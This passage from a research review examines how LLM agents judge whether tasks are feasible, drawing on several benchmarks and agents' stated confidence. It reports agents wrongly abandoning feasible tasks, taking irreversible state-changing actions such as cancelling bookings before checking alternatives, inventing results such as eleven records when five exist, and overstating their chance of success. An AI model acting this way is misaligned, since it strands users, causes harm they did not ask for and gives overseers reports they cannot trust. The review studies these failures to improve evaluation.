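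Zhang and colleagues' annotation work shows how hard it is to judge a plan from a log. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on 184 annotation tasks, drawn from failures of 127 multi-agent systems, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first-round annotations. When an agent had browsed the web, the log didn't show whether the plan could have worked, so the experts had to visit the sites themselves to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best score for identifying the exact step was 14.2%.

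*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. None of them is an unjustified judgement that a plan can work, though Cemri and Pan don't present the list as exhaustive. The closest is proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification, which made up 6.8% of the failures they counted. The repeated Theranos searches would probably count as step repetition (15.7%). Other misjudged plans could be classified as not knowing when to stop or as missing verification.

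These labels mostly describe how a misjudgement showed up, or what failed to catch it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to a chain of agents that committed to a confident probability on thin evidence. It classifies the case as inadequate output checking, because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. The label is fair, but a developer who saw only the label might add a final check and leave the overconfident agent unchanged.

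More recent taxonomies come closer to identifying misjudged plans. *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control devices, sorts 27,252 failed attempts by 22 models into twelve categories. One category, "Feasibility & conflicts", belongs to a group that covers failures to identify information gaps. But even when a plan is labeled infeasible, someone still has to check what the agent knew to tell whether it misjudged the plan or made a reasonable bet.

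### Where attribution stands in 2026

Research on failure attribution has grown quickly, but its goal has changed little. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) likewise scores methods on finding the responsible agent and the decisive step. *DeFA* (2026) adds a score for naming the type of failure, and reports how often a method picks a step within one or three steps of the correct one.

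The datasets are much larger than they were in 2025. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers injected an error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that failed as a result. The labels are therefore reliable, and they cover 18 types of error, including planning errors. But because every case starts from a successful run, the dataset can't include tasks that no plan can complete.

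High scores on such data can also be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three general-purpose models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, on 311 Who&When Pro runs of a text-game agent. The models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of the runs. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on other tasks found it in all 311. The classifier read each step separately, so it must have picked up wording that the injection left behind.

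The ranking changed when agents had made the mistakes on their own. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both injected and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The results on natural errors are more relevant here because a misjudged plan in a deployed agent is a natural error. However, the test set had only 55 natural errors, and AFTraj's natural errors came largely from different kinds of tasks than its injected ones.

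Misjudged plans are harder to find than ordinary mistakes. In one error that Xu and Gao discuss, the text-game agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step noted that the book wasn't there. A reviewer can catch this by comparing two lines of the log. When the dentist agent cancels the Thursday appointment, no line contradicts it, so the reviewer has to notice that a line is missing.

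### When the plan was good and the run still failed

Misjudged plans may account for only a small part of agent failures. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents human-written plans for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. The plans began as experts' annotations of the essential steps. A model turned these into about three subgoals per task, which the researchers corrected by hand.

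The agent, running on gpt-5-nano, completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks. With the same plans, claude-haiku-4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and gemini-flash-2.5 on 17.3%. An LLM judged all the outcomes. These are small, cheap models from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how often stronger agents fail. They are still good evidence that, for some agents, better plans would not prevent most failures.

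Many of the agent's problems were in execution. With gpt-5-nano, 34.2% of all actions left the page unchanged, and the agent sometimes repeated a failed action more than three times. In addition, 32% of its direct jumps to a web address led to links that didn't work. Aghzal and colleagues count these as execution failures, which is right if the plan is the human's list of subgoals. But an agent that jumps to an address it has never seen is also assuming that the page exists. Wang and colleagues define a plan as a goal plus the action meant to reach it, so by their definition each of these jumps could be a small misjudged plan. The share of failures that counts as planning failures therefore depends on how finely the evaluator divides the run, and we can't tell from the 36.4% success rate how often bad feasibility judgements are to blame.

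Aghzal and colleagues also let the agents revise plans that the models had written. After one round of exploring the site and replanning, the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks, even though the new plans resembled the human ones less. This suggests that the original plans lacked facts about the site that the agents found by exploring, though part of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

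An agent can also write a plan and then not follow it, in which case a failed run hardly tests the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then passed each plan to an ordinary ReAct loop, which chooses one action at a time. A rule-based checker counted a plan as followed if all its checkable steps appeared in the run in the right order, even if the agent took extra actions.

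On three benchmarks of household, web and software tasks, the agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On WebArena, another set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. They followed longer plans less often. In the household game ALFWorld, agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

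These rates are rough. The checker's agreement with two human annotators was weak, with kappa scores of 0.31 and 0.34 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators' agreement with each other was barely higher, at 0.35. Abandoning a plan can also be right. An agent that finds the clinic closed should stop trying to book there, but this checker would count the skipped booking as a departure. When diagnosing a run, it makes more sense to compare each action with the agent's plan at that moment, including any revisions.

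Oota and colleagues also built executors that force the agent to follow the structure of its plan. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 48% of tasks when the plan was only text in the ordinary loop. It succeeded on 84% with an executor that split the task into subgoals and assigned each to a worker, and three retries raised that to 96%. Most of the tasks it failed at first were therefore feasible. Retrying is an easy way to test feasibility, but only a success is conclusive, because another failure may repeat the same mistake.

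Reading the plan is a poor substitute for such a test. Oota and colleagues had an LLM rate the quality of each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3, and the correlation between rating and success was never stronger than 0.181. Most average ratings were near the top of the scale, which limits how strong a correlation can be. Still, a plan to book a clinic appointment for Friday at three reads equally well whether or not the clinic is open then, so an evaluator has to check the opening hours to know if the plan could have worked.

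## Testing whether an agent notices that a task cannot be done

Checking facts such as opening hours after every failed run is slow. An evaluator can instead build infeasible tasks, which no plan can complete given the available tools, the rules and the actual facts. The evaluator then counts how often an agent stops.

The evaluator can make the dentist task infeasible by removing the booking tool, making the request contradict itself ("Friday afternoon, before eleven in the morning"), or having the clinic close at noon on Fridays. An agent can spot the missing tool by reading its tool list and the contradiction by reading the request, but it can learn about the closing time only by querying the clinic. Only the early closing therefore tests how the agent judges a plan before it has the deciding fact. Most published results come from tasks where the agent could work out from the start that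 no plan would succeed.

### Taking away the tools a task needs

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, turned feasible tasks into infeasible ones with an automatic method called FeasiGen. It needs tasks with a fixed list of tools, because an agent that could find new tools elsewhere might get around the removal. The method has four steps:

1. Run several agents on the feasible task and keep the traces (the records of tool calls) of the runs that succeed. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.
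2. List the tools in each successful trace and find those that appear in all of them. If trace $j$ used the set of tools $S^{(j)}$, the shared tools are $C = \bigcap_j S^{(j)}$.
3. Remove the shared tools from the task's tool list $\mathcal{T}$, which leaves $\mathcal{T}' = \mathcal{T} \setminus C$.
4. Check a sample by hand.

In the dentist task, one agent might read the calendar before it searches for slots, and another might skip the calendar. Both have to call the booking tool, so FeasiGen would remove that tool.

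This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 tasks in four public datasets. Two annotators independently checked whether any remaining tool could do the task in 283 of the infeasible cases. They disagreed on 12, settled those by discussion, and confirmed 268 of the 283 (94.7%) as infeasible.

The 15 failures show the method's main weakness, which is that agents can all use the same tool without needing it. In eight cases, another tool did the same job. For example, FeasiGen removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two more, the user's request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. The annotators gave no clear reason for the other five.

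Cheng and colleagues then tested nine models. They used a system prompt to instruct each model to assess feasibility before acting and, if a required tool was missing, to reply only with "STOP" and the reason. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent continues instead of stopping. Averaged over the four datasets, it ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. GPT-OSS-120B was close to GPT-5.5 at 24.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro continued on 54.6% of infeasible tasks, even though it completed more of the original feasible tasks than any other model.

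The 107 customer-service tasks from $\tau$-bench were the hardest for most models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with all but one of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer chains of tool calls make a missing tool harder to notice. An agent that has to look up a customer, find an order and then issue a refund may not realise at the start that it will need the refund tool.

Every agent had the full tool list in its context, so an agent that carried on with an impossible task had usually misread or ignored evidence it already had. These failures are therefore closer to reasoning errors than to misjudging a plan because information was missing.

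Runs that carried on also used more tokens, averaging 3,900 to 10,300 depending on the model, compared with 1,300 to 3,800 for runs that stopped. For a given model, runs that carried on used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens. Some of that gap may come from the tasks, since models may stop more readily on short ones.

### Reasoning, size and a separate planner

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, lowered the false continue rate of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.7% to 61.1% and that of Qwen3.5-122B from 72.4% to 57.8%, but raised that of the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 40.0% to 44.7%. This last result contradicts their statement that reasoning consistently improves detection. The traces suggest that the largest model did worse because, with reasoning on, it tended to offer helpful extras, such as outside services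 the user could try, whereas without reasoning it just said that it had no suitable tool.

Size doesn't predict the rate well either. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the 9B version was the worst and the 397B the best, but the 27B (48.9%) did better than the 35B and the 122B. In the older Llama 3.1 family, the rate rose by 29.3% from the 70B model to the 405B, which was more likely to keep trying alternatives.

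The most striking result comes from splitting the work between two models, a planner and an executor. Cheng and colleagues report that this cut the false continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. But the 54.6% belongs to DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone, and the 17.5% to DeepSeek-V4-Pro carrying out plans by GPT-5.5, which already managed 23.5% alone. Much of the fall could therefore come from handing the judgement to a better judge. Comparing each model alone with the same model as planner avoids this problem:

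| Model | False continue rate alone | As planner, with another model executing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

Every model did better as a planner than alone, and the two that were worst alone became the best. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a planner has to list the capabilities a task requires before it calls any tool, so it finds out early if one is missing. That is plausible, but a planner may also just be quicker to stop on any task. The pairs ran only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%.

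In the hand check, about 5% of the sampled tasks turned out to be feasible, so an agent that judged every task correctly would carry on in about 5% of them. Qwen3.5-122B carried on in only 2.6%, so it probably stopped on some tasks that it could have completed, although the prompt encouraged this by banning workarounds with unrelated tools.

### What the false continue rate leaves out

A wrongful stop is a stop on a task that the agent could have completed. Cheng and colleagues' appendices include a combined score that credits stopping on infeasible tasks and completing feasible ones. Wrongful stops and ordinary failed attempts both lower this score, so it can't distinguish them. For the planner–executor pairs, the score uses the success rate the executor achieved when working alone, so it doesn't reflect the pairs' wrongful stops.

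The success rate on the original tasks limits how often an agent can have wrongly stopped on them. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of the original tasks in BFCL, a dataset of function-calling problems, so it wrongly stopped on at most 16.7%. On $\tau$-bench it completed only 19.4%, which gives a limit of 80.6%, too high to be useful.

The $\tau$-bench figures are also inconsistent. FeasiGen kept 107 of the 165 original tasks, supposedly because all three models used for construction had solved them. GPT-5.5 was one of those models, yet 19.4% of 165 is only 32 tasks. Either the construction stage used a looser criterion for success or allowed more attempts, or the instruction to stop made the model abandon tasks it could do. A wrongful-stop rate would help distinguish these explanations.

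Cheng and colleagues appear to have counted every run in which a model continued with an infeasible task as a correct completion, whether or not the answer was right. They report hundreds of these completions and suggest that the models had memorised benchmark answers. For GPT-5.5 on BFCL, the count is 106 of 445, or 23.8%, which is exactly its false continue rate there. The counts for the other models and datasets also match their false continue rates.

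In a hand check of 100 of these runs, 91% had produced a final answer without calling any of the required tools. Memorisation is one explanation, but a model can also define a word it knows without a dictionary tool. That answer would satisfy the user, and it counts as a failure only because the prompt forbade models from using their own knowledge in place of a missing tool. Some of these tasks are therefore infeasible only because of that rule.

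### Proving that no plan exists

With a formal model, researchers can prove whether a task can be done instead of relying on annotators' judgement. For *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A PDDL file lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. Software can then check every action and determine whether any plan reaches the goal. The LLMs saw only a prose description of each task.

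Ten of the tasks were unsolvable, two in each of five domains. Most were solvable tasks with a small change. In a delivery problem, the researchers removed the only truck in the destination city. In a block-stacking problem, the goal required a tower that loops back on itself. In a third problem, a robot had to move balls between rooms, but its grippers were neither free nor holding a ball, so it could never pick one up.

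Four models attempted the tasks in two settings. Offline, the model was given one of six prompting strategies, read the whole description, and wrote either a complete plan or the word "UNSOLVABLE". Online, it worked as an agent with one of three designs and could inspect the current state, act, or declare the task unsolvable. An action whose requirements weren't met ended the episode. This made 1,800 episodes.

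The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. This figure overstates how widely they could do so, because 13 of the 22 correct offline answers came from one task, the robot with the useless grippers. On the other nine unsolvable tasks, the offline models were right in 9 of 216 episodes, about 4%.

Only one of the 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks ended with the opposite mistake, a claim that no plan existed. Across all episodes, the models declared a task unsolvable 33 times and were right 32 times. They may rarely detect that a task is unsolvable, or they may often assign a substantial probability to this but almost never declare it unsolvable. Asking for numerical confidence could help distinguish these explanations.

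Both sets of instructions allowed models to stop. The online instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable, and the offline instructions gave the exact word to write. However, the offline instructions also told unsure models to "make the safest progress" with actions they could justify, which may have discouraged some from giving up.

### Acting without looking

The online agents had separate tools for inspecting the state and changing it, so Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues could count how often agents inspected the state before acting. Only 7.3% of actions came after a fresh query of the state. In 58% of the episodes where an agent acted, it never queried the state.

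This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because the task descriptions gave the full starting state and the effects of every action, and nothing happened by chance. A careful agent could have kept track of the state without queries. But about two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action that a query would have exposed.

The offline results support the same conclusion. GPT-4o solved up to 77.5% of the solvable tasks offline but at most 40.0% online, and the other three models also did worse online. Yet an online agent could have fetched the entire task description in four calls, worked out a full plan as it would offline, and carried it out within the step limit. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the most likely cause of the gap is that the agents committed to one action at a time, relying on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked.

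Adding a critic didn't help. The critic was a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action and could reject it. Agents with a critic recognised none of the unsolvable tasks in 40 episodes, while the basic agents recognised five. The critic barely changed the share of solvable episodes that ended in an impossible action (66%, against 67% without it), but it raised the share that ran out of steps from 0.6% to 15.0%, because every rejected proposal used up a step. The critic had the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state, so it had no independent way to check whether the agent was wrong.

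None of these figures should be used to describe current agents. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models because other researchers had designed the prompting strategies for models that don't reason at length on their own. They cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems, which is better but also an old result. The new study's sample is also small, with ten unsolvable tasks and one run for each combination of model and method.

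### Requests that leave something out

Tool lists and formal rules cover only some of the ways a task can be impossible. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled 4,209 planning cases and tested 12 models that can read both text and images. They created 400 unsolvable cases by breaking each of 100 solvable tasks in four ways. The models wrote plans without executing them, and an LLM judge checked whether each response contained an explicit refusal.

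| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Tool removed | Image missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 72% | 11% | 7% | 64% |
| Range over all 12 models | 60% to 80% | 6% to 65% | 2% to 75% | 11% to 89% |

The percentages are refusal rates, so higher is better. A single average would hide how much a model's rate can vary with the reason a task can't be done. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate for missing information and the lowest for missing images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most contradictory requests but made plans for 84% of the tasks whose essential tools were missing.

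Refusal rates were most even for contradictory constraints, probably in part because of how the tasks were worded. An LLM created the contradiction by adding a sentence or two about an obstacle. One request required a certain validation tool for saving a preference, but the tool had a "critical outage". An agent only needs to read the request carefully to see the conflict. For missing information, the LLM made the request depend on something private. One user wanted to add a phrase "that I mentioned in our phone call earlier" to a Twitter profile. Nothing in the request points out that the agent has no record of any call, so the agent has to notice this itself.

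The missing-information cases are the closest of the four to the dentist agent's mistake, because a normal-sounding request depends on a fact the agent doesn't have. But the dentist agent can look up the opening hours, while only the user knows what the phone call was about, so it is often best to ask them.

Added wording can also reveal that a task cannot be done. The tasks with removed tools contain new sentences about compliance and approved methods, and an agent could score well by refusing whenever it sees such language. Xu and Gao's word-frequency classifier exploited a similar weakness in failure-attribution data. A good control would keep the compliance sentence but leave the tool in place, so that the agent should go ahead with the task.

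Sun and colleagues also tested 300 cases where a tool had failed but the task was still feasible. They replaced the result of an important tool call with an error and added a substitute tool under a different name. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3VL-235B switched to the substitute in 76% to 78% of cases. GPT-4o did so in only 42% and more often turned to some other tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24% of cases.

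Giving up would have been wrong in these cases, and no model gave up in more than 2% of them. This suggests that models rarely stop when they should continue, but it covers only the single next step after an error. It can't replace measuring how often models wrongly refuse the 100 solvable tasks on which the unsolvable ones were based.

### Pairing each impossible task with a possible one

The simplest way to catch wrongful stops is to test every task in two versions, one that the agent should carry out and one that it shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs. The versions in a pair differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it acts on the first version and holds back on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random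 without reading the task can't average more than 25%.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, some much newer than GPT-4o. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for holding back. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 most often handled both tasks in a pair, at 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs, while GPT-5.5 reached 52.5%.

Of the two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action but only 65.4% of those that called for holding back. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively, and was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. A developer's choice between them would therefore depend on whether they looked only at completed tasks or only at the stopping rate.

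Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of obstacle. Among tasks where GPT-5.5 had succeeded on the feasible version, it correctly held back on 77.8% of the versions with insufficient tools. In Cheng and colleagues' test, it stopped on 76.5% of the infeasible tasks. The close match makes both figures more believable, though it may be partly luck because the two studies used different tasks and methods.

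Tasks with conflicting evidence were the hardest. In one, a document's own details gave its version as 2024, while the official registry gave 2025. The 17 models averaged 28% on pairs of this kind. Neither source looks wrong on its own, so an agent has to compare the two to find the conflict.

Not all of these obstacles make a task infeasible. In some pairs, the agent could carry out the action, but it is too risky to take without confirmation. The overall scores therefore measure restraint in general, which includes more than judging whether a plan can work.

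The benchmark does include cases much like the dentist's. In 97 of the pairs, the agent can discover the obstacle only by using its tools. In one example that Liu and colleagues describe, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some models cancelled the flight first, found no suitable seat, and told the user that the rebooking had failed.

In 74% of the failures on tasks with hidden obstacles, the agent had already seen the obstacle in a tool result and went ahead anyway, so better information gathering alone would not have fixed them. The other 26%, in which the agent had not seen the obstacle, best match the case of a plan misjudged on partial information.

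The models weren't noticeably more careful with tasks that involved a state-changing action, such as sending an email. They correctly held back on 58.5% of these tasks, and on 61.8% of those that asked only for information.

### Noticing a problem and stopping

A low stopping rate doesn't prove that an agent failed to notice the obstacle. *Agentic Self-Awareness* scores noticing and stopping separately. In one of its tasks, a user wants an agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Across 64 blocked command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the true obstacle in 54 but met the full standard for stopping in only 26. That standard required the agent to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task itself and give the correct reason.

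Some of that gap exists because the standard is strict. An agent that explains the problem clearly but skips the formal step gets no credit, although the user would have learned what they needed to know. Still, an agent that writes "only five records exist" and then produces eleven has a different fault from one that never counted the records.

The researchers also found that the software around an agent can inflate the score. When they let that software write the notice of abandonment instead of the agent, it produced valid notices for 53 of the 64 tasks.

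Rewarding an agent only for stopping correctly on blocked tasks can make it worse at feasible ones. The researchers used an automated search to improve the agent's prompts and control software without changing the model. When they selected for correct stops on blocked tasks, the score on the command-line tasks used in the search rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. On new tasks in a retail setting, the selected version stopped correctly on 8 of 32 blocked tasks, no better than before, and its success on feasible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

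A second search rewarded completing feasible tasks as well as stopping on blocked ones. On new retail tasks, the resulting agent completed 59.4% of the feasible tasks and never stopped wrongly. It stopped correctly on 10 of the 32 blocked tasks, but a difference of two tasks in single runs is too small to count as an improvement. On feasible command-line tasks outside the search set, the version selected only for stopping gave up wrongly 4.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the version selected for both.

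### What a sound test reports

A test should report both the rate of missed infeasibility and the rate of wrongful stops, because the relative number of each error depends on how common infeasible tasks are. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are infeasible. If it misses 24% of the infeasible tasks and wrongly stops on 2% of the feasible ones, it stops correctly 38 times and wrongly 19 times. A more cautious agent with rates of 4% and 10% stops correctly 48 times and wrongly 95 times, so it catches ten more infeasible tasks but abandons 76 more feasible ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the agent would do by continuing with an infeasible task, so it might be for bank transfers but hardly for web searches.

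The report should also state whether the agent was told that it could stop, and quote the instruction. Cheng and colleagues instructed models to assess feasibility before every task, which few ordinary users would do. Their false continue rates are therefore probably lower than they would be without the instruction. Running each task with and without it would measure its effect. The evaluator should do this for the feasible versions as well, since an instruction to look for problems may also cause wrongful stops.

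When the fact that decides whether a task can be done is hidden, the evaluator needs to define when the agent should stop. *Agentic Self-Awareness* defines this as the first point at which decisive evidence is available, which may be after a tool call. An agent that doesn't yet know the clinic's Friday closing time is right to search the schedule. Counting that search as a false continuation would reward agents that give up without looking.

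A final message that correctly reports failure isn't enough for a pass either. An agent that cancels Thursday before searching may still explain accurately why it couldn't book Friday. The evaluator has to check the order of the agent's actions, including in the paired version with a free Friday slot, where an agent can take the same risk and succeed.

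## Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed

A stopping test records whether an agent went ahead, but not how sure it was. An agent that cancels the Thursday appointment may have thought a free Friday slot was 95% likely or only 55% likely. Researchers have asked agents for probabilities on coding tasks, games and forecasts, and the answers are usually much too high. It is less clear what the numbers refer to and whether agents act on them.

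### What the number covers

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call the quantity P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

Here $t$ is the task, $M$ is the underlying model, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available when someone asks. Before the task, $\mathcal{I}$ is the request and whatever the agent can look up. During the task it also includes the steps taken so far, and afterwards it also includes the finished work.

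Success takes two things. The task has to be feasible, and the agent has to manage it. If $F$ stands for "the task is feasible", then

$$P(\text{success} \mid \mathcal{I}) = P(F \mid \mathcal{I}) \times P(\text{success} \mid F, \mathcal{I})$$

Suppose the dentist agent says it has a 63% chance of success. It might be 70% sure that a Friday slot exists and 90% sure that it could book one if one exists. Or it might be 90% sure of the slot and only 70% sure that it could work the website. Searching the schedule would help in the first case but do little in the second, where the user needs a more capable agent. An evaluator could ask the agent for the two probabilities separately and check that their product matches its overall estimate. None of the studies in this section did so.

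Most of them used solvable tasks, which fixes the first factor at 1. The coding tasks in the SWE-bench collections, for example, come from real issues that developers later fixed, so a working change exists for each. An agent that is overconfident on such tasks is mostly overestimating its own ability. Feasibility still matters somewhat, because an agent can choose an approach that can't work on a solvable task. But the initial estimate covers every approach the agent might try, and nobody graded the approaches individually.

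Researchers also have to make sure that the agent's estimate comes from before the attempt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) switched off the models' reasoning for short coding tasks, because a reasoning model could solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning and then report how it went. Kaddour and colleagues let their agents read the code but not run or change it, so that an agent wouldn't base its estimate on its own half-finished attempt.

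### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. Three models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted the tasks. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success in four ways:

- Before the attempt, it explored the code and read the issue.
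- At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, it assessed the run so far, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion.
- After the attempt, it reviewed the finished patch.
- In another version of the review, its instructions were to look for bugs before giving a number.

The average estimates were as follows.

| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After a bug hunt |
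|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Only one of the 18 estimates is below the actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions on failed tasks were at least 0.7, while 11% of predictions on successful tasks were below 0.3.

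The estimates also did little to separate successes from failures. AUROC, which is 0.5 for a coin flip, was 0.62 before execution and 0.58 after it for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. It was higher before execution for all three models, even though those estimates were made with less information. But each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the intervals overlap heavily (0.50 to 0.75 against 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT), and none of the differences is statistically significant.

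Kaddour and colleagues suspect that agents shown a finished patch pay more attention to how plausible it looks and less to how hard the task was. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the qutebrowser web browser. Before execution, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk: it didn't know the exact key the browser engine expected. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. This is the closest the study comes to a misjudged plan, because the deciding fact was missing at the start and the estimate rose without any sign that anyone had found it.

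The estimates made during execution fell as the run went on, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Confidence dropped in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but about equally in successes and failures. Claude's fell slightly further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38). Gemini did better on AUROC, which rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

Claude's estimates of success rose from 17% three-quarters of the way through the run to 61% for the finished patch. Progress in the last quarter may explain some of the increase, but the prompt had also changed. With the earlier prompt, the agent assessed a run in progress and could see its false starts, while with the later one it saw only the result. A developer who set a threshold using one prompt could not reuse it with the other.

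### Looking for bugs

The bug-finding prompt gave the best calibration for all three models. ECE, the average gap between stated and observed success rates, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The prompt also raised the cost of a review from \$0.23 to \$0.52.

A lower ECE could mean that the agent found real faults or just that it lowered all its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on good and bad patches. GPT's fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, so looking for bugs lowered its estimates without making it better at telling good patches from bad ones. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to past success rates, calibrated the estimates much better, with an ECE of 0.01.

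That 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because GPT's estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. The fitted curve therefore has to map nearly every estimate to around 35%. Like the "constant" agent's estimates, the results are calibrated but of little use for choosing among patches.

The bug search may have given the other two models useful information. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, though neither model's difference is statistically significant. One of the failed patches was a one-line change that added a field to a list. A reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, but the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the field and gave it 25%.

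Predicting the model's overall success rate for every task would have been more accurate than using the estimates from the bug-hunting agents, which did best of the single prompts. The constant prediction would have a Brier score (lower is better) of $0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.23$ for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the bug-hunting agents scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. It requires a record of how often the agent succeeds, but no estimates from the agent.

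Checking whether several models agree is not a reliable safeguard either. Before execution, all three models' estimates of success were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

All the reviewers had read-only access, so they couldn't run tests. A deployed agent usually can, and a failed test is better evidence than a reading of the patch. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

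### Confidence over a long task

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the task, and did so much more often. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left. The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the task.

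All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and later fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to how quickly confidence grew. The models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which separated these from the tasks they went on to fail. Confidence on the failed tasks rose more slowly, but by the later steps it had closed much of the gap. Early estimates from these models therefore distinguished successes from failures better than late ones. For most of the OpenAI models, AUROC rose as the work progressed. After submitting and reviewing their answers, four of the ten models discriminated significantly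 better than they had after the first call.

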